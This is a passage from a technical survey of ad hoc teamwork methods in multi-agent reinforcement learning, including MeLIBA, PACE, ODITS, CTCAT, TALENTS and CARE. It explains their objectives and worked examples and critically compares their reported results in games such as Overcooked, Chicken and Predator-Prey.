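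A variational autoencoder learns both latents. Its encoder, like LIAM's, is a recurrent network that reads the history, but it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number instead of a single value. These describe a bell-shaped distribution, $q_t$, which is wide when the agent is unsure. During training, the decoder receives random draws from $q_t$ and predicts all the teammate's remaining actions in the game, whereas LIAM's decoder predicts only the current step. MeLIBA's decoder is also recurrent, so it can carry the mental state forward and predict, for example, that the teammate will start helping in two steps.

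Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the actions the teammate went on to take, from step t to the end of the game. Calculating this probability would require an average over every possible character and mental state. MeLIBA instead maximises a quantity that cannot exceed its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(\tilde a_{t:H}\mid s_t)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\tilde a_{t:H}\mid s_t,m,m_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)$$

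Zintgraf and colleagues derive the bound by rewriting the average over all latents as a weighted average over draws from $q_t$, then moving the logarithm inside the average. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the right-hand side is never larger than the left.

The expectation on the right measures how well the belief predicts the teammate's actions. For each draw from $q_t$, the decoder assigns a probability to every action the teammate took, and the logarithms of these probabilities are added. For ten actions, the sum is about −1.1 if each has probability 0.9 and about −6.9 if each has probability 0.5. A narrow, wrong belief leads to poor predictions on nearly every draw.

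The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step. Each game starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one latent number then moves to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the term is about 0.82, so the move is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction term by more than that. MeLIBA compares each belief with the previous one, whereas many variational autoencoders compare every belief with the same fixed distribution. Bayes' rule similarly uses the latest posterior (the updated belief) as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

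In practice, the updates follow Bayes' rule only loosely. Zintgraf and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.05, so the penalty for the move in the example would be only about 0.04, and the weighted objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The belief can therefore narrow on weaker evidence than an exact update would require. The KL term also penalises changes in the mental state, even though the mental state is supposed to change. The standard deviations are safer to treat as a rough signal of uncertainty than as exact probabilities.

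MeLIBA's policy takes the state and the belief's means and standard deviations as inputs. LIOM, an earlier method by Papoudakis and Albrecht, instead gives the policy a random draw from the belief. In the two-type example, a draw would point to one type, and the policy could receive the same input whether the belief gave that type a 50% or a 99% probability. As in LIAM, the reward gradients do not reach MeLIBA's encoder.

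### MeLIBA's results in two games

The first test was a repeated game of Chicken, a competitive game in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. Both get 1 point if both swerve, and both lose 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The opponent swerves only after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. The ego agent has 13 rounds to identify the type and exploit it. The Bayes-optimal strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type. After that, the ego agent swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve again, and drives straight when it does. Against the opponent that needs two swerves, this earns 8 points every three rounds, compared with 3 if both drivers keep swerving.

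MeLIBA learned this strategy with only one number for character and one for mental state. The character number separated the three opponents within a couple of rounds, and its standard deviation shrank as evidence came in. The mental-state number encoded the count of swerves.

In the cooperative game Treasure Hunt, two agents on a 10×10 grid collect coloured coins and take them to the matching bank. They earn 0.1 points per coin collected and 1 per correct delivery. Two of the possible teammates each collect a single colour, and a third alternates between colours. The ego agent does best if it works out which coins its teammate is targeting and collects the others.

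| Agent | What its policy uses | Chicken | Return in Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | Means and standard deviations for character and mental state | Learned the optimal strategy | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA-m | Means and standard deviations for character only | Fell short | 10.0 |
| LIOM | A random draw from a belief about one permanent latent | Fell far short | 10.2 |
| RL² | A recurrent memory trained on reward alone | Learned the optimal strategy | 7.7 |

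A policy that could not adapt earned only 1.3 in Treasure Hunt. MeLIBA, MeLIBA-m and LIOM did not differ significantly there, so the policy did as well with a random draw as with the full belief. MeLIBA's lead over RL² must therefore have come mainly from learning to predict the teammate, which LIOM also does. A simple classifier could identify the teammate accurately from MeLIBA's latents, but less accurately from RL²'s memory.

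MeLIBA-m beat LIOM by a wide margin in Chicken, but this may be weaker evidence for representing uncertainty than it looks, because RL² also learned the optimal strategy without an explicit belief. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that random draws from such a small latent made LIOM's training unstable. Giving LIOM ten latent numbers helped, though it still did worse than MeLIBA. The draws may have hurt LIOM by adding noise rather than by hiding its uncertainty.

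Neither game tested whether the ego agent can look for hidden evidence, because MeLIBA assumes full observability. The ego agent sees the whole state and every teammate action, even after training. In Treasure Hunt, it can learn the teammate's favourite colour just by watching while it collects coins. RecBayes, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, does not need full observability, but it has no step for planning how to learn more.

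The agents were also trained and evaluated with the same small sets of hand-written players, so these results do not cover held-out teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026) later retested MeLIBA with held-out teammates. MeLIBA did better than a memory-based agent in Overcooked, about the same in foraging, and worse in a small version of Hanabi.

### How PACE rewards the search for evidence

An agent that maximises its return over a long enough interaction will in principle learn to look for evidence about its teammate whenever doing so increases that return, but training may never discover this behaviour. The agent has to look for the evidence, interpret it correctly and change what it does, and its return does not improve until it can do all three.

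Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, built a version of Overcooked in which the ego agent prepares dishes on the left side of a kitchen and its teammate delivers them on the right. The teammate handles only the ingredients and dishes of its favourite recipe, one of nine. A wall hides the lower half of the kitchen from anyone in the upper half. The ego agent can learn more about its teammate by walking to the lower half, but the trip earns no reward, so agents trained in the usual way soon stop going there.

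Their method, PACE, adds a reward for identifying the teammate. An encoder processes each of the ego agent's observations and actions, averages the results within each episode, and then averages across the episodes played so far with this teammate. A classifier uses the resulting embedding to assign a probability $b_t(k)$ to each teammate k in the training pool. If the true teammate is $k^*$, the ego agent's reward during training is

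$$r_t+c\,b_t(k^*)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and the coefficient c shrinks steadily to zero as training goes on. The added reward encourages information-gathering actions, because a more informative history lets the classifier give the true teammate a higher probability. It also favours early identification, since the agent collects it at every step. PACE doesn't use this reward after training, when nobody can tell it who the teammate is.

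Ma and colleagues tested PACE over five episodes with each of nine teammates outside the training pool. PACE delivered the right dish in 55% of episodes, compared with 5% for LIAM and 10% for a version of LIAM that remembered earlier episodes. An agent that knew the teammate's preference in advance succeeded every time. That is a severe standard for agents that must discover the preference, because one that spent its whole first episode learning the preference and then never failed would score 80%.

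LIAM's failure is unsurprising because its decoder trains the encoder to interpret what the ego agent sees but gives the policy no reason to seek out more observations. Results from versions of PACE with parts removed are consistent with this. The success rate was 14% with neither the identification task nor the added reward, 17% with the identification task alone, and 55% with both. In this kitchen, a better-trained embedding helped very little until the agent also had a reason to collect evidence. The full agent visited the lower half about once in five episodes.

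The held-out teammates were fairly similar to the training teammates. Both groups drew their favourite recipes from the same list of nine and otherwise differed only in small habits, such as which way to turn when two routes were equally short. When Ma and colleagues limited the training teammates to two recipes but kept the same test, the success rate fell to 19%.

PACE also led in two games with opponents. In a three-card version of poker, where a player sees the opponent's card only if neither player folds, PACE averaged 0.047 points per game over 100 games with each opponent. The best of the other agents averaged 0.027, and a best response to each opponent earned 0.077. During the first ten games, PACE played in a way that revealed the cards more often, despite some early losses as a result. In a chase game with one allied predator and two prey, the ego agent could visit watchtowers to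 see the whole map. PACE scored −3.93, compared with −4.34 for the next best agent and −2.82 for the best responses.

The poker experiments showed the same pattern as the two-round example. Agents trained for 20-game interactions did best in tests of that length, but over 150 games they averaged 0.046, compared with 0.053 for agents trained for 150. In the kitchen, a discount factor of 0.9 produced an agent that never explored, even with the identification reward. At that discount, a reward 30 steps away counts for 4% of its value.

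### Whether the identification reward can distract the agent

Rewarding an agent for identifying its teammate's type can lead it to gather information it has no use for. In the two-type example with one round left, the safe role leaves the true type's probability at 0.5, and committing raises it to 1. With PACE's added reward, the safe role is worth 6 + 0.5c and committing is worth 5 + c. If c is greater than 2, the agent commits, giving up a point of task reward for information it can't use because no rounds remain.

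The added reward in PACE was large enough early in training for this to matter. In the kitchen, c started at 0.2, and there were 18 training teammates. Identifying the teammate with certainty therefore earned about 0.19 more per step than having no idea. Over 50 steps, that came to more than 9 points, compared with 10 for serving a correct dish. Ma and colleagues chose the coefficients to put the two kinds of reward on a similar scale at the start.

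The reward probably also encourages the agent to learn some things that are useless. There were 18 teammates and nine recipes, so each recipe had two teammates on average. Once the ego agent knows the recipe, it can still double its identification reward by working out which of the two it has met. If they differ only in how they turn corners, that knowledge has almost no value under Lidayan and colleagues' definition.

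Lidayan and colleagues also prove that an added reward must have the form $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$, where φ is any score of the history h, to guarantee that the best policy stays the best in every problem. Rewards of this form cancel out over the whole interaction and leave a constant that is the same for every policy, so they don't change which policy is best. PACE adds the probability itself at each step, so it has no such guarantee while c is above zero.

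An experiment by Lidayan and colleagues shows how much the form of the added reward can matter. An agent had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. When the added reward equaled the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first, the trained agent stuck with that lever too long, even when it was the worse one. When they used the same count as φ, the agent learned faster than with no added reward and still reached the optimal strategy.

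An added reward meant to measure information can still favour learning less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares ways of learning four yes-or-no facts. An agent rewarded for the total change in its probabilities gets 1.875 for learning all four facts at once, but 3 for learning three of them one at a time and never learning the fourth. PACE avoids this problem. If its classifier's probabilities are accurate, the expected probability of the true teammate is $\sum_k b_t(k)^2$. The paper proves that, with a finite list of possibilities, increasing this score over the long run always favours the more informative behaviour. The proof does not directly cover PACE, which adds up the score at every step, and it concerns how much the agent learns rather than how much the task needs.

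PACE guards against over-exploration mainly by fading the reward out. In the kitchen, c reached zero after 25 million of the 30 million training steps, leaving 5 million steps on task reward alone. In the chase game, c reached zero only at the end of training. Fading removes the incentive to over-explore, but further training may not undo habits the agent has already formed. In the kitchen, the agent visited the lower half only once in five episodes, which suggests that it did not explore excessively there. Ma and colleagues did not vary the starting size of c or train an agent without the fade, so it is unclear how much PACE's success depends on either choice.

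## Embeddings trained on the teammate's effect on team reward

PACE, LIAM and MeLIBA train their embeddings to identify the teammate or predict its behaviour, whether or not those details matter for the task. Some researchers argue that an embedding should instead capture how the teammate affects the team's reward, and therefore how the ego agent should adapt.

Teammates who behave differently can still have the same best response. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two agents who earn a reward by moving to the same landmark. If several teammates take different routes to landmark A, the ego agent's best response is always to go to A. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. A network trained to predict the teammates' actions would still have to learn every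 route.

Teammates can also look alike but require different responses. *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a coin game in which the team gains 100 points for each coin in either of the teammate's two colours and loses 200 for each coin in the third colour. A teammate that collects green and then red looks at first like one that collects green and then blue. If the ego agent mistakes the first for the second, it will pick up blue coins and lose points.

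Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before We Act* that two teammates can have identical, complete records of past behaviour and still react in opposite ways to something the ego agent has not yet tried.

### How ODITS works

Gu and colleagues' method, ODITS (Online aDaptation via Inferred Teamwork Situations), describes the "teamwork situation" at each step instead of assigning the teammate a lasting type. The situation depends on the environment's state $s_t$ and the teammates' current actions $\tilde a_t$. Different teammates can produce the same situation, and one teammate can produce many situations during a game.

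During training, a team encoder $f$ receives the full state and the teammates' actions, which the ego agent will not have later. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, and ODITS draws the description $c_t$ from it:

$$(\mu_c,\sigma_c)=f(s_t,\tilde a_t),\qquad c_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_c,\sigma_c)$$

ODITS has no decoder that reconstructs what the teammates see or do. Instead, $c_t$ has to help predict the team's return. A value network gives each of the ego agent's possible actions a score $u$, called its marginal utility, which represents the action's contribution to the team. An integrating network $G$ then combines the score of the chosen action with $c_t$ to estimate the return the whole team will earn from that point on. Training reduces the error in this estimate:

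$$\mathcal L_Q=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar G(u_{t+1},c_{t+1})-G(u_t,c_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward, $a'$ is the ego agent's next action, and $\bar G$ is a copy of $G$ updated only occasionally to keep the target stable. Gradients from this loss reach the team encoder, whereas LIAM stops reward gradients before they reach its encoder.

Another network generates non-negative weights for $G$ from $c_t$, so a higher $u$ never lowers the estimated team return. After training, the ego agent can therefore choose the action with the highest $u$ without using $G$.

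In Predator-Prey, one of the test games, the team earns 500 points when two predators try to capture the same prey at the same time, but loses 10 if only one tries. The training loss preserves information in $c_t$ about whether a teammate is joining in, because $G$ can't predict the return well without it. The route that teammate took adds little to the prediction. The training loss also preserves some information the ego agent doesn't need. If two other predators are capturing prey across the grid, the team's return is higher whatever the ego agent does, and $c_t$ has to reflect that too.

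The team encoder takes only the current state and actions as input, so $c_t$ can't represent a teammate's long-term habit unless the habit shows in that input. This is enough in the coin game, where the ego agent can collect whichever colour its teammate is collecting now. Gu and colleagues found that ODITS did better than AATEAM, a method that infers the teammate's type, when playing this game with new teammates.

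After training, the ego agent can no longer use the team encoder, so ODITS also trains a proxy encoder that reads only the ego agent's latest transition, $b_t$. The transition consists of the agent's previous observation and action, the reward that followed, and its new observation. The proxy encoder outputs another Gaussian distribution, and ODITS samples the embedding $z_t$ from it. Gu and colleagues expect this to work because changes in what the ego agent sees partly reveal what its teammates did. Unlike LIAM, ODITS requires the ego agent to receive the team's reward during the game, and that reward may not be available when the teammate is a person.

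A second loss ties $z_t$ to $c_t$. Gu and colleagues derive it from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They can't calculate the mutual information directly, so they train an estimator $q$ to predict the distribution of $z_t$ and penalise the difference:

$$\mathcal L_{MI}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t\mid b_t)\,\|\,q(z_t\mid c_t,b_t)\big)\Big]$$

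For example, if $z_t$ is a single number and both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, means of 0.8 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.5.

The loss is less closely tied to mutual information than it appears from the derivation. The derivation conditions on $b_t$, but the proxy encoder computes the distribution of $z_t$ from $b_t$ alone, so $c_t$ adds no information about $z_t$ and the conditional mutual information is exactly zero. The loss makes more sense as a matching penalty. In the published architecture, the estimator takes only $c_t$ as input, so the penalty favours values of $z_t$ that the estimator would predict from the true teamwork situation.

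The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_Q+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{MI}$$

with λ set to 0.001 or 0.0005, depending on the game. $\mathcal L_Q$ also trains the proxy encoder, which discourages it from satisfying the penalty by producing the same $z_t$ in every situation. $\mathcal L_{MI}$ updates only the proxy encoder and the estimator, so it does not push the team encoder to discard information that the ego agent can't see.

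The value network has a recurrent memory of the ego agent's observations and actions. A proxy decoder generates the weights of the network's final layer from the embedding $z_t$, so the same memory can lead to a different ranking of actions when $z_t$ changes. In Predator-Prey and the coin game, $z_t$ was a single number.

### Results with held-out teammates

Gu and colleagues tested ODITS in Predator-Prey with teams of two, four and eight, and in a game called Save the City with teams of two, four and six. In Save the City, the agents earn 100 points for each building they complete and lose 500 for each one that burns down. Some agents build quickly, some fight fires quickly, and others are moderately good at both.

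For each team size, Gu and colleagues trained 60 candidate teams, using five learning algorithms, four random seeds and three stages of training. They used a separate encoder to map how the candidates behaved, picked 15 that looked distinct, and randomly split them into eight for training and seven for testing. In each game, the ego agent replaced one member of a team. This procedure ensured that the teams behaved differently, but not that the ego agent needed to respond to them differently, so some of the variety may have been superficial in Rahman and colleagues' sense.

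ODITS did better with the held-out teams than three type-based methods (PLASTIC, AATEAM and ConvCPD, which also tries to detect when a teammate changes type) in all six settings. The published results are learning curves without exact final scores. The type-based methods were also at a disadvantage, because they were designed for an ego agent that sees the full state, and here it saw only part of it.

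Gu and colleagues also trained a single policy with all eight training teams and no way to tell them apart. In Predator-Prey with four or eight predators, this policy did worse than moving at random. Gu and colleagues think it got in its teammates' way. In Save the City, it did better than the type-based methods. An agent there can complete a building alone, so adapting to teammates matters less.

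None of these comparisons cleanly separates the benefit of the embedding from that of memory. The single policy had no memory, whereas ODITS's value network did. AATEAM has a recurrent network but uses it to match the teammate to a fixed list of types, so the list may explain its weaker results. Gu and colleagues also compared ODITS with QMIX, which did significantly worse in the two settings they tried, but QMIX is designed for training whole teams whose members stay the same. The most direct test kept ODITS's recurrent value network but replaced $z_t$ with a fixed random vector. This version did worse than the full method in both games, which suggests that the inferred embedding helped beyond what memory provided.

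Removing $\mathcal L_{MI}$ also hurt performance in both games. In another version, $G$ took $c_t$ as an ordinary input instead of using it to set its weights. This worked well in Save the City but poorly in Predator-Prey.

Chan and colleagues, who developed PADiff, later compared ODITS with other methods, training every agent only on recorded games. TAGET, from *Ad Hoc Teamwork via Offline Goal-Based Decision Transformers* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), also uses reward to adapt to teammates. It predicts the future team reward and intermediate goals. CQL is a general algorithm for learning from recordings and has no teammate model. The table gives each agent's average return with pools of four and eight held-out teammates.

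| Method | Predator-Prey | Level-Based Foraging | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODITS | 53.6 / 53.1 | 0.080 / 0.000 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| LIAM | 55.7 / 53.8 | 0.000 / 0.065 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| TAGET | 61.2 / 60.1 | 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.54 / 0.63 |
| CQL | 60.0 / 59.5 | 0.020 / 0.000 | 0.64 / 0.46 |

ODITS scored below LIAM in five of the six tests, though some of the gaps were small. CQL beat both in Predator-Prey and Overcooked, so neither kind of embedding made up for a training method poorly suited to recorded games. These results are weak evidence against ODITS as Gu and colleagues designed it, because ODITS normally learns by playing with its teammates and its proxy encoder is meant for partial observability, while Chan and colleagues trained it on recorded games and assumed full observability. TAGET's higher scores suggest that predictions of team reward can still be useful in this setting.

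### When a type hides differences between teammates

Even if all the teammates in a group call for the same response, that response may work much better with some of them than with others. In *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) describe a problem which they call type confounding. They show that an agent can learn the wrong response for the whole group if it ignores these differences.

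In their version of Predator-Prey, the ego agent chooses among four ready-made policies. Two of the policies had these success rates with two of the teammates:

| Teammate | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% |
| B | 96% | 88% |

Policy 1 is better with both teammates. But suppose the training data contains 1,000 games with each teammate. The ego agent used policy 1 in 900 of the games with A and policy 2 in the other 100. With B, it used policy 2 in 900 games and policy 1 in 100. Overall, policy 1 succeeds in about 46% of its games and policy 2 in about 80%, because policy 2 was mostly used with the easier teammate. An ego agent that treats A and B as one type would therefore choose policy 2. More data with the same imbalance would not correct the mistake.

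Xing and colleagues' correction, CTCAT, adjusts the reward from each game according to how often the ego agent used that policy with that particular teammate. The weight for policy π, teammate n and type θ is

$$w=\frac{p(\pi\mid\theta)}{p(\pi\mid\theta,n)}$$

The numerator is the share of all games with this type in which the ego agent used π, and the denominator is the same share for teammate n alone. In the example, the ego agent used policy 1 in 50% of all games, but in 90% of games with A and 10% of games with B. Policy 1's games with A therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and its games with B get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. When both policies' games are weighted this way, the success rate is 68% for policy 1 and 46.5% for policy 2. These are the rates the ego agent would have seen if it had tried each policy equally often with both teammates.

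The real data contained 10,000 games, which Xing and colleagues skewed to favour one of the worse policies. The ego agent watched its teammate for 5, 10 or 15 steps without acting and then chose a policy. CTCAT chose the best policy more often than LIAM, FIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS, by about 40%. Watching for longer improved most of the other methods by only about 10%. CTCAT without its correction also followed the skewed data, so the correction probably explains the gain.

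They also applied CTCAT to a medical study in which patients take the place of teammates. Open surgery had a higher recovery rate than closed surgery for both small kidney stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). But 263 of the 350 patients who had open surgery had large stones, which are harder to treat, so open surgery's overall recovery rate was lower (78% against 83%). A standard learning algorithm estimated success rates of 77% for open surgery and 83% for closed. CTCAT estimated 84% and 79%, correctly ranking open surgery higher.

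Training with CTCAT requires knowing which teammate took part in each game. This information is easy to get in simulation but may be difficult to get from recordings of people. The correction also assumes that the same response is best for every teammate in a group. If members of a group need different responses, the ego agent still has to tell them apart. In the Predator-Prey experiment, one policy was best with every teammate, so the results show that CTCAT can resist misleading data but don't show that it can adapt to different teammates.

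Type confounding should be less of a risk when each training game pairs the ego agent with a random teammate, as long as the agent's choice of policy does not depend on who the teammate is. Xing and colleagues list curiosity-driven exploration and stored games among the things that can break this independence.

### What a reward-trained embedding may leave out

An embedding trained on one task's reward may discard information that does not affect that reward. Suppose one cook in Overcooked always carries plates along the left side of the kitchen and another always uses the right. In a wide kitchen, this makes no difference to the score, so the embedding can be the same for both cooks. In a narrow kitchen, the ego agent needs this information to leave the correct side clear. LIAM's embedding would be more likely to include it, because its decoder has to predict where the teammate will go.

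A new teammate can expose the same gap even if the task doesn't change. In Rahman and colleagues' example, an ego agent that trains only with teammates who go to landmark A learns to go there whatever its teammate does. Its embedding does not need to represent the teammate's destination, and the agent fails with a teammate who heads for landmark B. A more detailed embedding would not fix this on its own, because the policy has never learned to go to B.

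Gu and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same game, so their results do not show how much information ODITS loses when the task changes. Open-OTAF, a later method, extends teamwork situations to teams whose members change, which is a different problem from a change in the reward. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes TEAMSTER, a method that learns how the environment works separately from how teammates behave. Learning separate models might make it easier for an agent to reuse what it knows about its teammates.

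CARE, a method for teams of robot arms, instead trains the embedding on predictions and uses reward only in a later step. Its encoder learns from demonstrations to predict future images and the teammates' behaviour, among other things. Li and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a separate network to estimate how the teammates' reactions to each possible action would affect the team's result.

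To obtain training data, Li and colleagues simulate each of the robot's possible actions from the same starting point under two conditions. In one, the teammates can react to the action. In the other, they give the same commands as if the robot had taken its usual action. For each condition, the researchers calculate how much better or worse the team does than with the usual action. The difference between the two results is the effect of the teammates' reaction. For example, if the robot waits, the team might do 1 point worse when the teammates can't react but 2 points better when they can, so the effect of their reaction is 3 points.

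The teammates' reactions changed which action was best in 108 of 180 test decisions. CARE, which was trained directly on the effect of these reactions, ranked the possible actions correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for a version trained on the separate simulated results, which contain the same information. Over 120 trials, CARE completed 85.8% of tasks and the other version completed 85.0%. All the robots ran copies of the same policy, so the experiment did not test CARE with unfamiliar teammates.

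## Teammates who change strategy, arrive or leave during a task

LIAM, MeLIBA and PACE all train with teammates whose policies stay fixed for a whole episode. Outside training, a cook may stop carrying onions halfway through a shift, or a second robot may arrive and take over the deliveries. The ego agent's embedding is then out of date, and most of its evidence comes from before the change.

### Why a long memory reacts late

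If the embedding is a plain average of features from every step so far, as PACE's is within an episode, the ego agent reacts later to a new teammate the longer it has worked with the old one. For example, if a second cook replaces the first after 100 steps, the new cook accounts for only 17% of the average after 20 more steps, and the two cooks don't count equally until step 200.

A fading average gives each step slightly less weight than the one after it. If the weight falls by 10% per step, the new cook accounts for more than half of the average after seven steps. But the estimate is noisier because it relies on fewer observations. For a cook who fetches an onion on 60% of trips, an average over 100 trips is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and the fading average by about 11.

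LIAM and MeLIBA have recurrent encoders, which learn how quickly to forget. But if the teammate never changes during a training episode, old evidence stays as useful as new, so training does little to teach the encoder to discard it.

Another option is to detect the change and start again. Mirsky and colleagues describe a type-based method with a separate network that processes the likelihood of each type over time as if it were an image, and detects the point where the pattern breaks. This helps when the teammate switches to a type that the ego agent has almost ruled out. Ma and colleagues use a simpler rule in PACE, which clears the stored history when the reward shows signs of a change. When they replaced the teammates after five of ten episodes in their divided kitchen, PACE succeeded in 43.5% of episodes, compared with 55.3% when the teammates stayed the same. A version of LIAM succeeded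 in 11.6%.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a method that assigns probabilities to whole profiles of a partner's capabilities. When the partner changed after five tasks, the method dropped its old estimate, and the Hamming distance between the estimated and true profiles (how many capabilities it got wrong) fell to about 0.1.

Those changes happened between episodes or tasks. Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, studied changes within an episode. Two simulated robot arms shared a small workspace, and one of them switched its behaviour once, with helping, competing, blocking and staying passive as the options. All the learned detectors trained on episodes with labelled switches. Every method detected every switch within five steps, or a quarter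 of a second. Within three steps, a transformer detected 82.5% of switches, a version of LIAM 62.4% and a standard recurrent network 33.2%. Naik and colleagues' own method, which also tracks sudden rises in its prediction error, detected 85.7%, the most of any method that had to infer the other arm's behaviour.

So a recurrent network can react to a change within a few steps if its training includes changes. The differences in speed also had little effect on collisions. Robots with a detector had between 0.99 and 1.29 collisions per episode after the switch, depending on the detector, while those without one had 2.34.

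### How TALENTS learns its strategies

TALENTS (Team Adaptation via Latent No-Regret Strategies) uses an explicit forgetting rule rather than relying on a recurrent network to forget. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes the method and tests it in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire.

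TALENTS first learns a space of strategies from 500 to 700 recorded games between trained agents. Like MeLIBA, it uses a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns 50 steps of an agent's behaviour into a distribution over an eight-dimensional latent vector, z. The decoder uses z and the agent's current observation to predict the agent's next 50 high-level actions, such as picking up a plate. Predicting this far ahead should favour encoding the agent's plans over details of its next move.

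Next, K-means groups the latents into K clusters around central points. The researchers choose K with a silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. In one kitchen the best K was 11. Each cluster serves as a type, so TALENTS returns to using a list of types, but learns the list from data.

TALENTS then uses the decoder to generate training partners. At the start of each training game, it picks a cluster and draws a latent z from it. At every step, the decoder maps z and the partner's observation to the partner's action. The ego agent receives the partner's cluster as input and learns a set of adjustments for each cluster that make some of its own actions more likely and others less likely, so one network learns a different response to each kind of partner.

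TALENTS infers an unfamiliar partner's cluster by using the decoder to predict what a partner from each cluster would do, then comparing those predictions with the partner's actual behaviour. Running the partner's recent behaviour through the encoder could also identify the cluster, but the researchers found this unreliable when the behaviour differs from the training data, especially with human partners.

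### The fixed-share rule

Let $w_{c,t}$ be the weight on cluster c at step t, starting at 1/K for every cluster. After the partner takes action $\tilde a_t$, the prediction loss for cluster c is

$$\ell_{c,t}=-\ln p(\tilde a_t\mid z_c,o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $z_c$ is a latent drawn from the cluster. The update has two parts:

$$\hat w_{c}=\frac{w_{c,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{c,t}}}{\sum_{k}w_{k,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{k,t}}},\qquad w_{c,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat w_{c}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

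The first part raises the weights of clusters that predicted the action well, and the learning rate η controls how strongly it does so. The second part redistributes a fraction α of the total weight equally among all K clusters. The ego agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the cluster with the highest weight.

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule if α = 0, and if α is above zero it is Bayes' rule for a partner who, with probability α at each step, picks a new cluster at random. Sharing stops any weight from falling below α/K, so TALENTS never rules out a strategy.

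This example has two clusters, A and B, with η = 1 and α = 0.05. For ten steps, the partner's actions have probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The partner then switches, which reverses these probabilities. Without sharing, each of the first ten steps multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, so they reach about a million to one. Each step after the switch divides them by 4, so the odds are even after ten steps and favour B after the eleventh. With sharing, the odds in favour of A never rise above about 29 to 1.

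| Steps since the switch | Weight on B, plain exponential weights | Weight on B, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.00002 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Fixed share favours B after three steps, and a longer first phase would hardly change this.

With its published settings, η = 0.2 and α = 0.4, TALENTS forgets much faster. In the same example, the weight on A stays below 0.60, and two steps of contrary evidence put B ahead. But a partner who always follows A would still take two unlikely actions in a row 4% of the time, so the ego agent would often change its response to a partner who had not changed. A lower α reduces these false alarms but slows the reaction to real changes.

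### Results with held-out agents

The researchers trained TALENTS separately on three pools of 24 policies each. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) combines fully trained self-play agents with earlier, less skilled versions of themselves. The Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) adds a reward for varied behaviour across the pool. Behaviour Preference (BP) agents earn bonuses or penalties for particular chores, such as plus 20 or minus 30 points for washing a plate.

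The comparison included GAMMA, which also trains with partners from a generative model but doesn't sort them into clusters, and a plain best-response agent, which learns one policy for the whole pool. The table shows average scores with 12 held-out agents.

| Training pool | Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| FCP | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
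| FCP | Plain best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| MEP | TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| MEP | GAMMA | 682 | 575 | 32 | 369 |
| MEP | Plain best response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| BP | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| BP | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| BP | Plain best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

TALENTS had the highest average in all nine comparisons outside Forced Coordination, though some leads were within the margin of error. In Ring with the behaviour-preference (BP) pool, for example, it scored 648 (standard error 17) against 640 (standard error 28). The held-out partners were also behaviour-preference agents, so they were least unfamiliar in the BP comparisons. TALENTS also led with the other two pools, and it outscored both alternatives with human partners in an online study.

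In Forced Coordination, where each cook can reach only part of the kitchen, the plain best-response agent performed best with every pool. The TALENTS paper attributes this to the method's training partners. If a generated partner is unskilled or uncooperative, the team earns almost nothing in this kitchen, so the ego agent has little reward to learn from. TALENTS also prioritises some partners during training, and here it favoured the ineffective ones.

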